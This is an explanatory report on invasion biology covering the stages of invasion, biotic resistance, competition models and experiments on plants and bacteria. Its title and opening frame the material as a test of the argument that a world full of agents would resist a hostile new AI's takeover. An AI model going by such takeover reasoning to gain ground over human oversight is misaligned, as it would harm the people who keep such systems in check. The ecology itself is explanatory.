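# What invasion biology says about newcomers displacing incumbents, and whether a world full of agents would resist a new AI

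## What is a biological invasion, and why compare a new AI agent to one?

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals through its own actions. Some writers on artificial intelligence make what this report calls the resistance argument, that a hostile new AI agent could not take over the world because the world is already full of capable agents that would compete with it, police it or outspend it. Ecologists have long studied a similar question: when can a newcomer gain ground in a place where others have settled and are already using the available resources?

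The parts of the argument have rough counterparts in nature. Competing agents resemble species that live on the same food, police resemble the predators and diseases that limit a population, and wealth resembles established species' control of light, water and space. The comparison proves nothing about AI by itself, but it is useful because biologists have watched many newcomers arrive, including ones that failed, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

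### The stages of an invasion

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, beyond the range it could reach by itself. Biologists call such a species introduced, alien or non-native, but they disagree about the word "invasive". Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues note in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (2024) that the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, reserves the word for introduced species that spread and threaten biological diversity, while other definitions don't require harm. The looser sense suits a question about how newcomers gain ground, whether or not they do damage. Here, an invasive species means an introduced species that has established itself and is spreading.

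For a long time botanists and zoologists described the process in different ways. Most botanists thought of barriers that a plant has to cross, most zoologists of stages that an animal population passes through. In 2011 Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, merged the two into a sequence of four stages, each with its own barriers:

- Transport, where the barrier is geography.
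- Introduction, where the barrier is captivity or cultivation. Many species skip it, because they travel as stowaways and land directly in the wild.
- Establishment, where the newcomers must survive and reproduce until the population sustains itself without further arrivals.
- Spread, where they must disperse and then cope with places less and less like the one where they started.

A population can fail to establish itself even when individuals survive and breed in the new place. It will still die out if its growth rate, averaged over many generations, is below zero. To spread, the population has to establish itself repeatedly, under new conditions each time.

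Many biologists add a fifth stage, impact, which is the newcomer's effect on residents and on people. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)*, a study of an invasive fish, credits the addition to Kolar and Lodge. Blackburn and colleagues leave impact out of the sequence because it can occur before a species has completed the other stages. A single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia, for example, had an effect there without founding a population. Some widespread species have no reported effect, though often this may only be because nobody has looked for one.

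A species that succeeds at one stage of invasion may fail at the next. Most house plants have been carried across oceans but have never spread outdoors. Some species spread widely and then collapse, which biologists call boom and bust. A species can also take hold after earlier introductions have failed, as starlings did in New York and pines did in the South African shrubland called fynbos. Blackburn and colleagues conclude that, to learn what gets a species past a barrier, researchers should compare the species that passed it with those that failed at the same barrier. If they compared widespread garden weeds with plants that nobody ever shipped, the differences would mostly reflect what gardeners like to buy rather than what helps a plant spread.

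These stages are less distinct in practice. Populations often linger between establishment and spread, and biologists have no widely accepted threshold for saying that a species has begun to spread, according to *The spread of non‐native species*, a recent review. The stages are still the best available way to avoid treating a species' arrival and its takeover as one event.

### One invader, stage by stage

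The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, is an Asian beetle that growers wanted because it eats aphids. People released it in North America from 1916, in Europe from 1982 and in South America from 1986 (Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues, 2010, *Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird*). So people repeatedly helped it cross the first two barriers, but for decades it failed at the third. Then a self-sustaining population appeared in Louisiana in 1988, and others followed in Oregon, Belgium, Argentina and South Africa by 2004. By 2017 the beetle was established in at least 59 countries outside its native range, according to *From effective biocontrol agent to successful invader* (Camacho-Cervantes, Ortega-Iturriaga and del-Val, 2017).

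Lombaert and colleagues compared genetic markers in beetles from the five invaded areas, from Asia and from a strain bred in Europe for pest control. They simulated many possible histories of the invasion and looked for the one that best matched the real data. They found that the population in eastern North America was the source of the South American and African ones. The European population also descended from it, with a large admixture of the pest-control strain. The researchers call this a bridgehead effect, in which one successful invasive population supplies the colonists for distant places. They suspect that an evolutionary change in eastern North America made the beetle a better invader. That would fit the long run of failures and the sudden successes, but the genetic data only show where the beetles came from, so they don't establish whether or how the beetles changed.

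*Ten years of invasion* (Roy and Brown, 2015) describes how the harlequin ladybird reached Britain by flight and among goods from the continent, without anyone releasing it on purpose. The first report came from an Essex village in 2004, and two sightings from 2003 were reported later. It survived its first winter, bred in 2005 and usually produced two generations a year. Between 2004 and 2008 it spread north at 105 kilometres a year. By 2009 observers had found it in 1,022 of the ten-kilometre squares that recorders divide the country into. Radar has detected ladybirds of this and one other species 1,100 metres above the ground, moving at 60 kilometres an hour. People also transported harlequins. One founding group reached a supermarket in Derby with a delivery, and the first harlequin recorded in Scotland arrived in a suitcase.

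The advance slowed in Scotland, where there are few breeding records, perhaps because the climate is both cold and wet. On Orkney and Shetland, recorders have found adults on imported produce but no young. The species was thus stuck at the establishment stage there while it was spreading through England, a few hundred kilometres away.

The evidence on impact is mixed. Roy and Brown report that the ranges of seven out of eight native ladybirds shrank in Britain as the harlequin arrived, a correlation based on volunteers' records. Kenis, Nacambo and colleagues (2020), in *Long Term Monitoring in Switzerland Reveals That Adalia bipunctata Strongly Declines*, counted beetles at 40 sites over eleven years. On broadleaved hedges, the harlequin made up 27% of all ladybirds in 2007 and between 60% and 80% from 2008 onwards. The two-spot ladybird, the most common native there at the start, fell from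 150 specimens in 2007 to at most one a year from 2010. No other native clearly declined, although three of them also lack defences against being eaten by the harlequin. The harlequin stayed in the minority in meadows and rarely passed 1% on spruce.

The Swiss count is better evidence of how ladybird numbers changed, because populations vary widely from year to year and the team used the same method throughout, mostly at the same sites. But it covers one small region and has almost no data from before the harlequin arrived. The British data cover a whole country but measure where species occur, not how many ladybirds there are, and either can change without the other. On the Swiss hedges, at least, a newcomer became by far the most common species while most of the resident species remained.

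### Elton's proposal

The classic statement that resident species keep newcomers out comes from Charles Elton's *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), a short book for lay readers that expanded three BBC radio talks he had given the year before. Elton was an Oxford zoologist who had helped found animal ecology and had worried about introduced species since the 1920s. Few researchers cited the book before the 1990s, but it is now the most cited source in the field.

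Elton noticed that far more invasions fail than succeed, and he wanted to know what stopped them. For example, the white dead-nettle is a woodland plant in the Caucasus, but in England it had grown for hundreds of years along roadsides and field edges without entering the native woods. He pictured newcomers arriving in a habitat that was already crowded. Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where he worked, held some 2,500 known species of animals in less than two square miles. An arriving animal would "search for breeding sites and find them occupied", and look for food that others were already eating. Elton called this ecological resistance, and warned that the term "largely describes ignorance and not knowledge".

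Elton had good cause to be careful, since newcomers also fail for other reasons. Canadian waterweed reached Britain in the 1840s and clogged its rivers so badly that barges at Cambridge needed extra horses. After the 1860s it dwindled everywhere, and he could not say whether its genes, a missing nutrient or something else caused the decline. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) confirm in *Foreword to Chapter Six*, part of their notes to the book's second edition, that the cause is still unknown.

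Elton then made a bolder proposal, that communities with few species are easier to invade, and more prone to violent swings in numbers, than communities with many. He gave six reasons. The first was that in mathematical models of one predator and one prey, both populations rise and fall steeply without any shock from outside. The second came from laboratory cultures. When the Russian ecologist Georgy Gause kept one predator species with one prey species in the 1930s, one or both tended to die out, and he could keep the mixture going only by adding fresh animals.

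The other four reasons came from the field. Small islands, especially remote ones with few native species, seemed more vulnerable to newcomers than continents. Cultivated land also seemed more vulnerable. Farmers simplify it by growing foreign plants that lack most of the animals that would feed on them, planting one crop at a time, and killing much of what else lives there. Tropical forests, which are rich in species, appeared to have no insect outbreaks. Elton first heard this from three foresters, who told him that the problem did not arise where they worked. The last reason came from orchards. When apple growers in Nova Scotia changed the spray they used against a fungus, scale insects multiplied enormously on the trees. The new spray spared the scale insects but killed two natural enemies, one of them a parasite, that had kept their numbers down.

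Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, judge that only one of the six reasons bears directly on invasions and one more does so indirectly, probably the ones about islands and farmland. Most of the others concern stability, and a community whose numbers stay steady could still be easy to enter. Parts of the case for stability have also weakened. In 1973 the theorist Robert May showed that more complex models of food webs are on average less stable, and in the same year Elton, who by then had more data, gave up his claim about tropical forests.

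The remaining cases, islands and farmland, differ from a mainland forest in more than their number of species. A ploughed field has few species, but ploughing has also just killed the plants that would have competed with a weed. Elton wrote that his brief survey of the evidence could introduce a point of view but not prove it, and he listed exceptions, such as the American grey squirrel's success in English woods. Researchers did not test his idea systematically until decades later.

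### What it means for a community to be full

Elton's picture depends on the idea of a full community, which takes a few terms to explain. A resident is a species already established in a place when a newcomer arrives. A species' niche is the conditions and resources it needs, together with its effects on them. The two-spot ladybird's niche includes the aphids it eats on broadleaved trees and the fact that it leaves fewer of them for others.

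Elton's "ecological resistance" is now called biotic resistance. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the reduction in a newcomer's performance that the native community causes. On the paper's reading of Elton, a species-rich community resists newcomers because it leaves them less room free of competition and is more likely to contain an enemy that can suppress them. A newcomer can meet biotic resistance and still spread, as a plant might if it set half as many seeds among natives as it would on bare ground.

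Biologists also distinguish invasibility, which is how open a community is to newcomers, from invasiveness, which is a species' capacity to invade. Invasibility depends on climate and soil as well as on the residents. A cold, wet climate may prevent a ladybird from establishing itself on an island even if the resident beetles have no effect on it.

"Full", or saturated, can mean two things. A community is saturated in its resources when the residents use all of whatever limits growth, such as nitrogen in a meadow or space on a rock. It is saturated in its species when no species can join unless another disappears. The second condition is much stronger and does not follow from the first. Suppose the plants in a meadow take up all the nitrogen, and a new plant arrives that can take some of it from them. The residents may each become a little scarcer but all persist, so the meadow gains a species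 while its nitrogen is still fully used. Elton asked whether the dead-nettle, if it had entered the English woods, would have replaced a native plant or "just added one more to the list". He thought this perhaps the most important problem in his book.

### The main explanations

Musseau and colleagues work from a list of 39 hypotheses in invasion biology about why newcomers succeed or fail. Six of these are the most relevant to whether a settled community can keep a newcomer out.

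The first explanation, resistance by residents, is Elton's own. The second, enemy release, is the advantage a newcomer gains by leaving behind the predators, herbivores and diseases of its native range. In Elton's example, Californians grew their eucalyptus trees from seed, so the Australian insects that eat eucalyptus stayed in Australia. South Africa and New Zealand imported young trees and got several of the insects with them. The third explanation is that newcomers succeed where they find an unused niche, meaning food or space that no resident exploits. The fourth is disturbance, which is any event that kills residents or frees resources, such as a fire, a flood, ploughing or a pulse of nutrients. The fifth is the island setting, which may matter for reasons other than islands having few species. The last is the number of arrivals, or propagule pressure, which includes both how many individuals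 arrive at a time and how many times they arrive.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they are hard to separate in the field. A wheat field, for example, is disturbed, has few species and is sown with a crop that has left many of its enemies behind. Blackburn and colleagues group the causes of failed establishment by whether they lie in the species, the place or the particular introduction, and add that the cause is often a combination. The harlequin ladybird seems to fit this description. Seventy years of releases in North America produced no lasting population, so repeated arrivals alone were not enough. Yet most of the populations that did establish show little of the loss of genetic diversity expected from a few founders, which led Lombaert and colleagues to conclude that the founders were numerous or multiplied very quickly after arriving.

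## When can a newcomer grow where every resource is already in use?

In theoretical models, biologists can study residents' resistance separately from the other influences present in the field. Theorists imagine a resident population that has grown as large as it can, add a few newcomers, and work out whether the newcomers increase. Ecologists call this the growth-when-rare test, or the invasion criterion. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019) describes it as a common thread in new ecological theory, although few researchers use the available methods to apply it to real species.

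### The growth-when-rare test

The usual starting point is a pair of equations that build on work by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who modelled interacting species independently in the 1920s. Suppose that one resident species (species 1) and one newcomer (species 2) compete for the same resources:

Change in residents per unit of time = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + bN₂) / K₁)

Change in newcomers per unit of time = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + aN₁) / K₂)

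- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of residents and newcomers.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species grows, per individual, when nothing crowds it.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities. A species living alone stops growing at this number, because births only just replace deaths.
- a is the effect of one resident on the newcomers, relative to the effect of one extra newcomer. If a is 0.6, ten residents hold the newcomers back as much as six more newcomers would.
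- b is the effect of one newcomer on the residents, on the same kind of scale.

Before the newcomers arrive, the residents are at their carrying capacity, so N₁ equals K₁. The first newcomers are so few that N₂ is close to zero. Substituting these values into the second equation gives a growth rate per newcomer of r₂ × (1 − aK₁/K₂). The newcomers therefore increase if K₂ is greater than aK₁, meaning that their carrying capacity exceeds the residents' carrying capacity times the effect of one resident on the newcomers. Their own growth rate, r₂, affects how fast their numbers change but not whether they rise or fall.

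Likewise, if the newcomer has taken over and only a few residents are left, the residents recover when K₁ is greater than bK₂. The two tests together give four outcomes. In the table, the place can support 1,000 residents or 800 newcomers, and only a and b vary.

| a | b | A few newcomers among residents | A few residents among newcomers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | increase (800 > 600) | increase (1,000 > 400) | both persist, with about 857 residents and 286 newcomers |
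| 0.6 | 1.3 | increase (800 > 600) | decline (1,000 < 1,040) | the newcomer replaces the residents |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | decline (800 < 900) | increase (1,000 > 400) | the residents repel the newcomer |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | decline (800 < 900) | decline (1,000 < 1,040) | the outcome depends on starting numbers |

Setting both growth rates to zero gives the numbers in the first row, which are (K₁ − bK₂)/(1 − ab), or 600/0.7, for the residents and (K₂ − aK₁)/(1 − ab), or 200/0.7, for the newcomers.

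Here the residents had used the resources so fully that the place could not support one more of them. The newcomer still grew, because 1,000 residents limited its growth only as much as 600 of its own kind would have, and the place could support 800 of its kind. That might happen if the newcomer's roots reached a different depth, or if it fed at another time of year. A community can therefore have no resources left for more of its resident species and still have room for another species.

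The newcomer's early growth is the same in the first two rows, because b hardly matters while newcomers are scarce. Someone who saw only that growth could not tell whether the residents would lose a seventh of their population or all of it.

In the last row, neither species can increase from a few individuals while the other is abundant. Ecologists call this a priority effect, because the species that arrives first usually stays. Newcomers can still displace the residents if enough of them arrive. If both species grow at the same rate when uncrowded, the equations require newcomers to outnumber residents by more than 2.5 to one. A full population of 1,000 residents would withstand 2,400 newcomers arriving at once but would lose to 2,600. If something had first cut the residents to 100, 260 newcomers would be enough. In the third row, the residents win however many newcomers arrive.

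Founding numbers matter in a similar way when newcomers have to spread across space. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (2026) models newcomers that start in a patch and must expand outwards through residents. Even a stronger competitor can fail if its patch is too small. For a given competitive advantage, the patch must be larger when the two species compete more intensely, because they thin each other out along the border, which slows the advance.

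The same test applies when there are many resident species. Each resident species' effect on the newcomer is its population size multiplied by the effect of one individual. The newcomer grows if its carrying capacity is greater than the sum of these effects. *A phase transition between the niche and neutral regimes in ecology* (2013) credits the test to the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins.

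A newcomer that passes the test can still fail, because a lone newcomer may die before it breeds. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) adds chance to the equations for two species with equal carrying capacities. When the population is large, a single newcomer succeeds with a probability of roughly 1 − a, or about 40% if a is 0.6. The newcomer in the first two rows of the table has a lower carrying capacity than the residents, and by the same reasoning its chance would be about one in four.

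### The lowest-resource rule

The numbers a and b summarise competition without specifying what the species compete for. A second body of theory, which the American ecologist David Tilman did much to develop, starts with the resource.

In a meadow where nitrogen limits growth, the resident grass multiplies and draws nitrogen from the soil until the amount left is just enough for births to replace deaths. Ecologists call this level R*. It is never zero, because the grass needs some nitrogen in the soil to survive. If R* for the grass is 3 units, a newcomer that needs at least 4 will die out, but one that needs only 2 can grow on what the grass leaves. As that newcomer grows, it pulls the level below 3, and the grass starts to decline. Eventually the species that can persist on the lowest level of the resource excludes the others.

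On this account, arriving first gives residents no lasting protection. They can starve out any species that needs more than they do, but not one that needs less. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) treat the rule as experimentally confirmed but also cite a paper with a different view. Tilman says in *The ecological consequences of changes in biodiversity* (1999) that his competition experiments in the 1970s were the first to show that theory could predict which species would win.

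The rule is less strict when more than one resource is scarce. Two species of algae can live together if one runs short of nitrogen first and the other runs short of phosphorus first. Tilman showed that, in theory, any number of species can coexist if the ratio of two limiting resources varies from place to place. The theory also provides a mechanism for Elton's idea about species-rich communities. A mixture of plants with different needs should leave less of each limiting resource unused than a single species does, so a newcomer would have to live on less.

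### Being different and being better

A newcomer can thus get in by being different from the residents or better than them. The ecologist Peter Chesson put both routes into one framework, now called modern coexistence theory, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine applied it to invasions in *Plant invasions and the niche* (2009).

A niche difference makes each species limit itself more than it limits its competitor. A deep-rooted plant among shallow-rooted ones suffers most from other deep-rooted plants, so it grows fastest when it is rare and loses that advantage as it spreads. A fitness difference is an advantage that does not depend on rarity, such as a lower R*, more seeds per parent or fewer enemies. (Biologists who study evolution use "fitness" in another sense.) In many models of competition, a newcomer's growth when rare is proportional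 to the sum of the two:

Growth when rare = s × (fitness difference + niche difference)

Here, s only converts the units. The fitness term is negative when the residents are the better competitors, but the newcomer can still grow if the niche term is large enough to outweigh it.

In the Lotka-Volterra equations for two species, the overlap between the niches is √(ab), and the newcomer's fitness relative to the residents is (K₂/K₁) × √(b/a). The newcomer gets in if its relative fitness is greater than the overlap, and the residents survive if it is less than 1 divided by the overlap. In the first row of the table, the newcomer is the weaker competitor, with a relative fitness of 0.73, but it gets in because its niche is different enough that the overlap is only 0.55. In the second row, its fitness is 1.18 and the overlap is 0.88, so the residents disappear because they could have survived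 a fitness of only up to 1.13. In the third row, the newcomer fails because its fitness of 0.60 is less than the overlap of 0.67. In the last row, the overlap is above 1, which means that the species hold each other back more, on average, than they hold back themselves, and this is the condition for a priority effect.

Overlap and fitness are not independent, since both rose between the first row and the second, where only b changed. The framework is therefore more useful for classifying outcomes than for isolating their causes.

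Niche differences help a newcomer enter, but they also help the residents survive its arrival. The newcomers that do the most damage should therefore be those that need the same things as the residents and are much better at getting them. MacDougall and colleagues discuss plants that take nitrogen from the air, which most residents cannot do. That difference lets these plants into poor soils and should make coexistence easier. But the extra nitrogen also lets them grow tall and shade their neighbours, so the harm they do often comes from competition for light.

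Most introduced species that establish themselves stay scarce and have little effect. The same authors infer from this that niche differences are usually large enough for coexistence. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody had measured those differences for most invaders. Li, Tan and colleagues (2018) found that both niche and fitness differences mattered in laboratory bacteria, as they report in *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*.

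### Model communities with many residents

In 1990 the ecologist Ted Case extended the test to whole simulated communities. He set the effects of competing species on one another at random, and obtained stable communities by either discarding unstable combinations or adjusting the carrying capacities. He then introduced newcomers with traits drawn from the same random distribution as the residents'. According to *The Ghost of Competition Present* (Miller, terHorst and Burns, 2009), newcomers succeeded less often when a community had more species and when its species competed more strongly.

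*Elton revisited* (Levine and D'Antonio, 1999) reviewed Case's work and other models of diversity and invasion. In all of them, richer communities, meaning those with more species, were harder to enter. Case's newcomers often failed even when they competed as well as the residents did. He attributed this to priority effects, which became more common as the number of species rose. A rich community could settle into several stable combinations of species, some of which might have included the newcomer, but a newcomer that arrived in small numbers could not shift the community from one to another. A few newcomers increased at first, but their growth changed the numbers of the other species in a way that then drove the newcomers extinct. These "indirect failures" were rare, though less so in rich communities.

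Resistance also builds up because a community consists of the species that survived earlier competition. In a model by Miller and colleagues, ten species, each with a carrying capacity of 1,000, migrated repeatedly into an empty habitat. The average competitive effect of one species on another was 1.0. Within 50 to 100 generations, two to four species usually remained and kept out the rest. The survivors had an average effect of only 0.79 on one another but 1.07 on the species they excluded.

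A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose there are three surviving species, and each individual counts as 0.79 competitors to the other two species. Each species then settles at about 388 individuals, for a total of 1,163. To an outsider, each of those individuals counts as 1.07 competitors, so the outsider faces the equivalent of 1,244 of its own kind where only 1,000 can live. It declines, even though it is no worse than the average species in the original pool.

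Species that never established themselves could still affect which others did, through their repeated arrivals. In 49% of the communities, removing a single unsuccessful species from the pool changed which species made up the final community.

*Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026), which also uses randomly generated communities, fits the general pattern. In its communities, invaders most often fail, less often succeed by displacing one or more residents, and least often succeed without displacing any. An invader's chance of success falls exponentially as the number of resident species rises, and faster than exponentially as the residents' total population grows.

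How far to trust these models depends on their assumptions. Case's simulated communities had reached equilibrium before the newcomer arrived, which natural communities rarely do. Every species met every other, which is realistic only over small areas. The most important assumption is that newcomers came from the same distribution as residents. Giving newcomers a faster growth rate made little difference in Case's simulations, as the simple test suggests. But Levine and D'Antonio expect the number of resident species to matter little when a newcomer is a better competitor than all of them, or uses different resources. The three-species example supports this. If each resident counted as 0.8 competitors to the newcomer instead of 1.07, the newcomer would face the equivalent of 930 of its own kind and would grow, even though the community itself would be unchanged.

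### An experiment with bacteria

Jeff Gore's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these ideas on living communities. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, collected 80 kinds of bacteria from soil, tree leaves and the Charles River. They built 17 communities in small wells, each from a different set of 20 species. Every day they diluted each community thirtyfold with fresh food and added a trace of its 20 original species to imitate migration. By the sixth day, between two and nine species survived in each well. The researchers then introduced a small amount of a species from outside the original 20 and continued the experiment for another six days. They counted the invasion as a success if the newcomer made up more than 0.08% of the community at the end, a threshold far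 below a takeover.

About 7% of roughly 120 invasion attempts succeeded. Contrary to Elton's expectation, newcomers succeeded more often in communities with more species. They succeeded in 13% of attempts where six to nine species had survived and in 3% where two to five had survived.

The team traced this to whether the communities' populations were stable. In nine communities they had settled down, while in the other eight, interactions between species kept them rising and falling. Newcomers succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts on the fluctuating communities and in 1 of 60 on the stable ones. The fluctuating communities also held about twice as many species, which explains why richer communities were invaded more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations open temporary opportunities for a newcomer. As Elton expected, the stable communities were harder to invade, but here they had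 fewer species. The contrast rests on only nine successful invasions, though simulations with the Lotka-Volterra equations produced the same pattern.

The researchers then tested communities without the extra glucose and urea, which make these bacteria compete more strongly, partly by causing them to change the acidity of their surroundings more. Without the supplement, 56% of invasions succeeded, eight times the rate with it. When the team also started communities from 12 species instead of 20, the figure rose to 85%. So a larger starting pool made invasion harder, as Case's models and Elton's idea would suggest. The number of species living in a well was by itself a poor guide to whether an invasion would succeed, because that number depended on the starting pool, on how strongly the species competed and on whether their numbers fluctuated.

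The best single predictor of invasion success was the survival fraction, the share of the original species that persisted until the newcomer arrived. The correlation between the two across all the communities was 0.77. Each original species had already faced much the same challenge as the newcomer, so if half of them survived, another species picked at random should have about an even chance.

Under strong competition, however, newcomers did worse than the original species had. Between 10% and 45% of the original species had survived in the first 17 communities, but only 7% of the later arrivals got in. Hu and colleagues interpret the gap as a priority effect, which also appeared in their simulations when competition was strong. The newcomers that succeeded under strong competition also changed the communities more, altering 53% of the list of surviving species, compared with 39% where competition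 was weak.

How well a newcomer grew alone was a poor predictor of its success. The fastest grower, a species of *Bacillus*, succeeded in 2 of 37 attempts, while a *Pseudomonas* with ordinary growth succeeded in 16 of 35. Results like these would be expected from the growth-when-rare test, because its outcome doesn't depend on how fast the newcomer grows when uncrowded.

Nobody knows how far these findings extend beyond bacteria. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* (2025), Jonathan Levine, who also worked on the plant studies above, doubts that rapid fluctuations matter much in forests or grasslands, where trees and perennial grasses can live for decades. He thinks such fluctuations could be important among insects or plankton.

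The effect of strong competition may also depend on whether residents are suppressing the newcomer or one another. A later study of gut microbes, *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success*, also finds that newcomers do worse when residents suppress them more, but it finds that suppression among the residents makes invasion easier. The extra nutrients in the earlier experiment probably strengthened both kinds of competition, so it could not separate their effects. The growth-when-rare test suggests why these effects might be opposite. A newcomer is held back by each resident's effect multiplied by the number of residents, and residents that suppress one another are less numerous.

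## Do species-rich communities keep newcomers out?

Elton proposed that communities with many species are harder to invade, and most theoretical models support this. In Gore's experiments with bacteria, however, newcomers did better in the wells that held more species. Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns plants, which stay in place and which researchers can sow in any mixture. For a long time, experiments and surveys on plants seemed to contradict each other.

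### Experiments with sown mixtures

Natural species-rich and species-poor communities also differ in soil, climate and history. Researchers can hold these factors constant by sowing different numbers of native species in neighbouring plots, then measuring how newcomers fare in each. Theodore Kennedy and colleagues (2002), in *Biodiversity as a barrier to ecological invasion*, studied small grassland plots of this kind in Minnesota. The plots with more species had fewer invading plants, and a smaller share of those plants grew large. Invaders in the richer plots were more crowded and had a wider variety of species as neighbours.

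A mixture of species can resist newcomers for two reasons. Its species may together use the available resources more completely than one species could, which ecologists call complementarity. Or, because it has more species, the mixture may simply be more likely to include one very strong competitor, which they call a selection effect. If the selection effect explained all of the resistance, a land manager who knew the strongest competitor could sow it alone and get the same protection.

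For *Biodiversity increases resistance of grasslands against plant invasions under multiple environmental changes* (2024), Cheng, Liu and colleagues pooled 1,010 observations from 25 grassland experiments. Each experiment varied the number of sown species and another condition, such as temperature, rainfall or grazing. On average, invaders weighed less or covered less ground in mixtures than in single-species plots, and the gap grew with the number of species in the mixture. Mixtures with a larger growth advantage over single-species plots also had a larger advantage in resisting invaders. That fits both explanations, because either process would increase a mixture's growth.

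Warming widened the gap by making the single-species plots, but not the mixtures, easier to invade, while drought narrowed it by making the single-species plots harder to invade. Cheng and colleagues suggest that introduced plants suffer more from drought than natives do, and that a mixture's denser canopy keeps the soil moist for both residents and invaders.

Some experiments find that diversity has little or no effect on invasion. *Functional Richness and Identity Do Not Strongly Affect Invasibility* (2017) followed seedlings of bitou, an invasive shrub, in dune communities built from different combinations of grasses, herbs and shrubs. The seedlings established themselves in every combination, so including more of these plant types was not enough to keep bitou out. With only five replicates of each combination, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

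### How strongly residents resist

By 2004 there were enough experiments to compare the sources of resistance. In *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004) found that competitors, herbivores and the diversity of the residents all had large negative effects on invading plants, while soil fungi did not. Herbivores reduced invaders' success as much as competitors did. But Levine and colleagues found little evidence that any of these repelled invasions completely, and concluded that residents rarely prevent an invasion and instead limit how abundant the invader becomes.

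Sheppard and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 experiments published between 1987 and 2023, which included 1,468 measurements of how introduced plants performed. To measure how residents affect newcomers, they excluded any competition or diversity experiment in which the introduced species was planted before the natives or at the same time.

They expressed each result as the difference in performance between newcomers that faced resistance and those that did not, divided by the usual spread among replicates. The overall average was −0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to −0.67. If performance follows a bell curve, the average newcomer facing resistance did worse than about 78% of those without it. That is a substantial handicap, but we can't tell from it whether the newcomers would eventually have died out.

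| Source of resistance | Experiments | Typical comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 116 | native plants present or absent | strongest effect |
| Enemies above ground | 90 | herbivores or leaf diseases present or absent | second strongest |
| Diversity | 48 | richest or poorest native mixture | worse performance, but no effect on survival |
| Enemies below ground | 35 | live or sterilised soil | no consistent effect |

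The competition experiments (first row) compare a native community with bare or cleared ground, whereas the diversity experiments (third row) compare two native communities. So the table shows that having residents at all matters more than having many species of them. The soil result may be misleading, because live soil contains both fungi that help plants and organisms that harm them, and their effects could cancel out.

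Sheppard and colleagues found little sign that different kinds of resistance reinforce each other, as they would if a plant weakened by competitors then succumbed to insects. In 43 of 65 cases, the combined effect of two kinds of resistance was about the sum of their separate effects, and in only three was it larger. The sample is small, since only 28 of the experiments tested two kinds at once and not all of those could be used for this comparison.

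In 62 of the experiments, researchers had also planted native species that were new to the plot. Resident species held these back about as much as they held back the introduced plants. Resistance of this sort therefore seems to be an obstacle that any species faces when joining a community, rather than a special defence against introduced species. Cheng and colleagues did find that diversity made the most difference against introduced plants, but they could make that comparison in only some of their experiments.

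Individual results varied widely around these averages. Almost all of the differences between results in Sheppard and colleagues' data were too large to be sampling error, and the source of resistance and the aspect of performance together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how a particular meadow will affect a particular weed.

### The invasion paradox

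Surveys of natural vegetation often show the opposite of what the experiments suggest. Over large areas, the places with the most native species also tend to have the most introduced ones. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* (2024) recounts that Stohlgren and colleagues reported this for plants in 1999, and that Fridley and colleagues later named the conflict between surveys and experiments the invasion paradox. According to *Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis* (2026), Peng and colleagues pooled 204 correlations from 101 surveys and found that native and introduced plant richness rose together on average, and more strongly when the surveyors used larger sampling areas.

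The usual explanation is that the same conditions favour both native and introduced species. A warm region with varied soils and plenty of water, for example, suits many plants of both kinds. Levine and D'Antonio took this view in 1999, attributing the pattern to resources, disturbance and other factors that vary with diversity. They added that invaders and residents must be more alike than biologists often assumed.

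An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that surveyors examine three small plots in a fertile valley and three on a poor plateau:

| | Native species per plot | Introduced species per plot |
|---|---|---|
| Valley | 10, 12, 14 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Plateau | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 2, 1 |

Within each landscape, a plot with two more native species has one fewer introduced species, as Elton would expect. But the valley averages 12 native and 4 introduced species per plot, while the plateau averages 6 and 2. The valley has more introduced species even though its native species keep some out. Someone who compared only the two landscapes' averages would wrongly conclude that native species attract introduced ones.

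Size also matters because larger areas contain more kinds of habitat. A square metre of meadow may offer one kind of soil and one level of shade, so most of its plants compete directly. A square kilometre contains ditches, banks, woods and paths, and an introduced species can establish itself in one of these habitats without outcompeting the residents of the others.

The evidence at small scales doesn't fit this account neatly. *Invasion intensity influences scale-dependent effects of an exotic species* (2019) notes that studies of areas below 25 square metres often report a negative relationship between native and introduced richness, but that newer analyses find no consistent one. Some negative relationships may also be a result of arithmetic. If a plot has room for only ten plants and all ten belong to different native species, it cannot contain any introduced species, whether or not the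 natives resist them. Freshwater fish in the United States don't follow the pattern either. *Spatial Scaling of Non-Native Fish Richness across the United States* (2014) reports that native and introduced richness rose together over large areas, but in the smallest areas, which were parts of river catchments, the number of introduced species first rose and then fell as native richness increased.

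The two sides disagreed partly because they measured different things. Surveys usually count introduced species. *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* (2022) reports that most small-scale studies that found resistance measured the invaders' weight, survival or density instead. The paper argues that ecologists should drop the claim that the numbers of native and introduced species are negatively related at small scales, but it accepts that native richness can reduce invaders' performance there.

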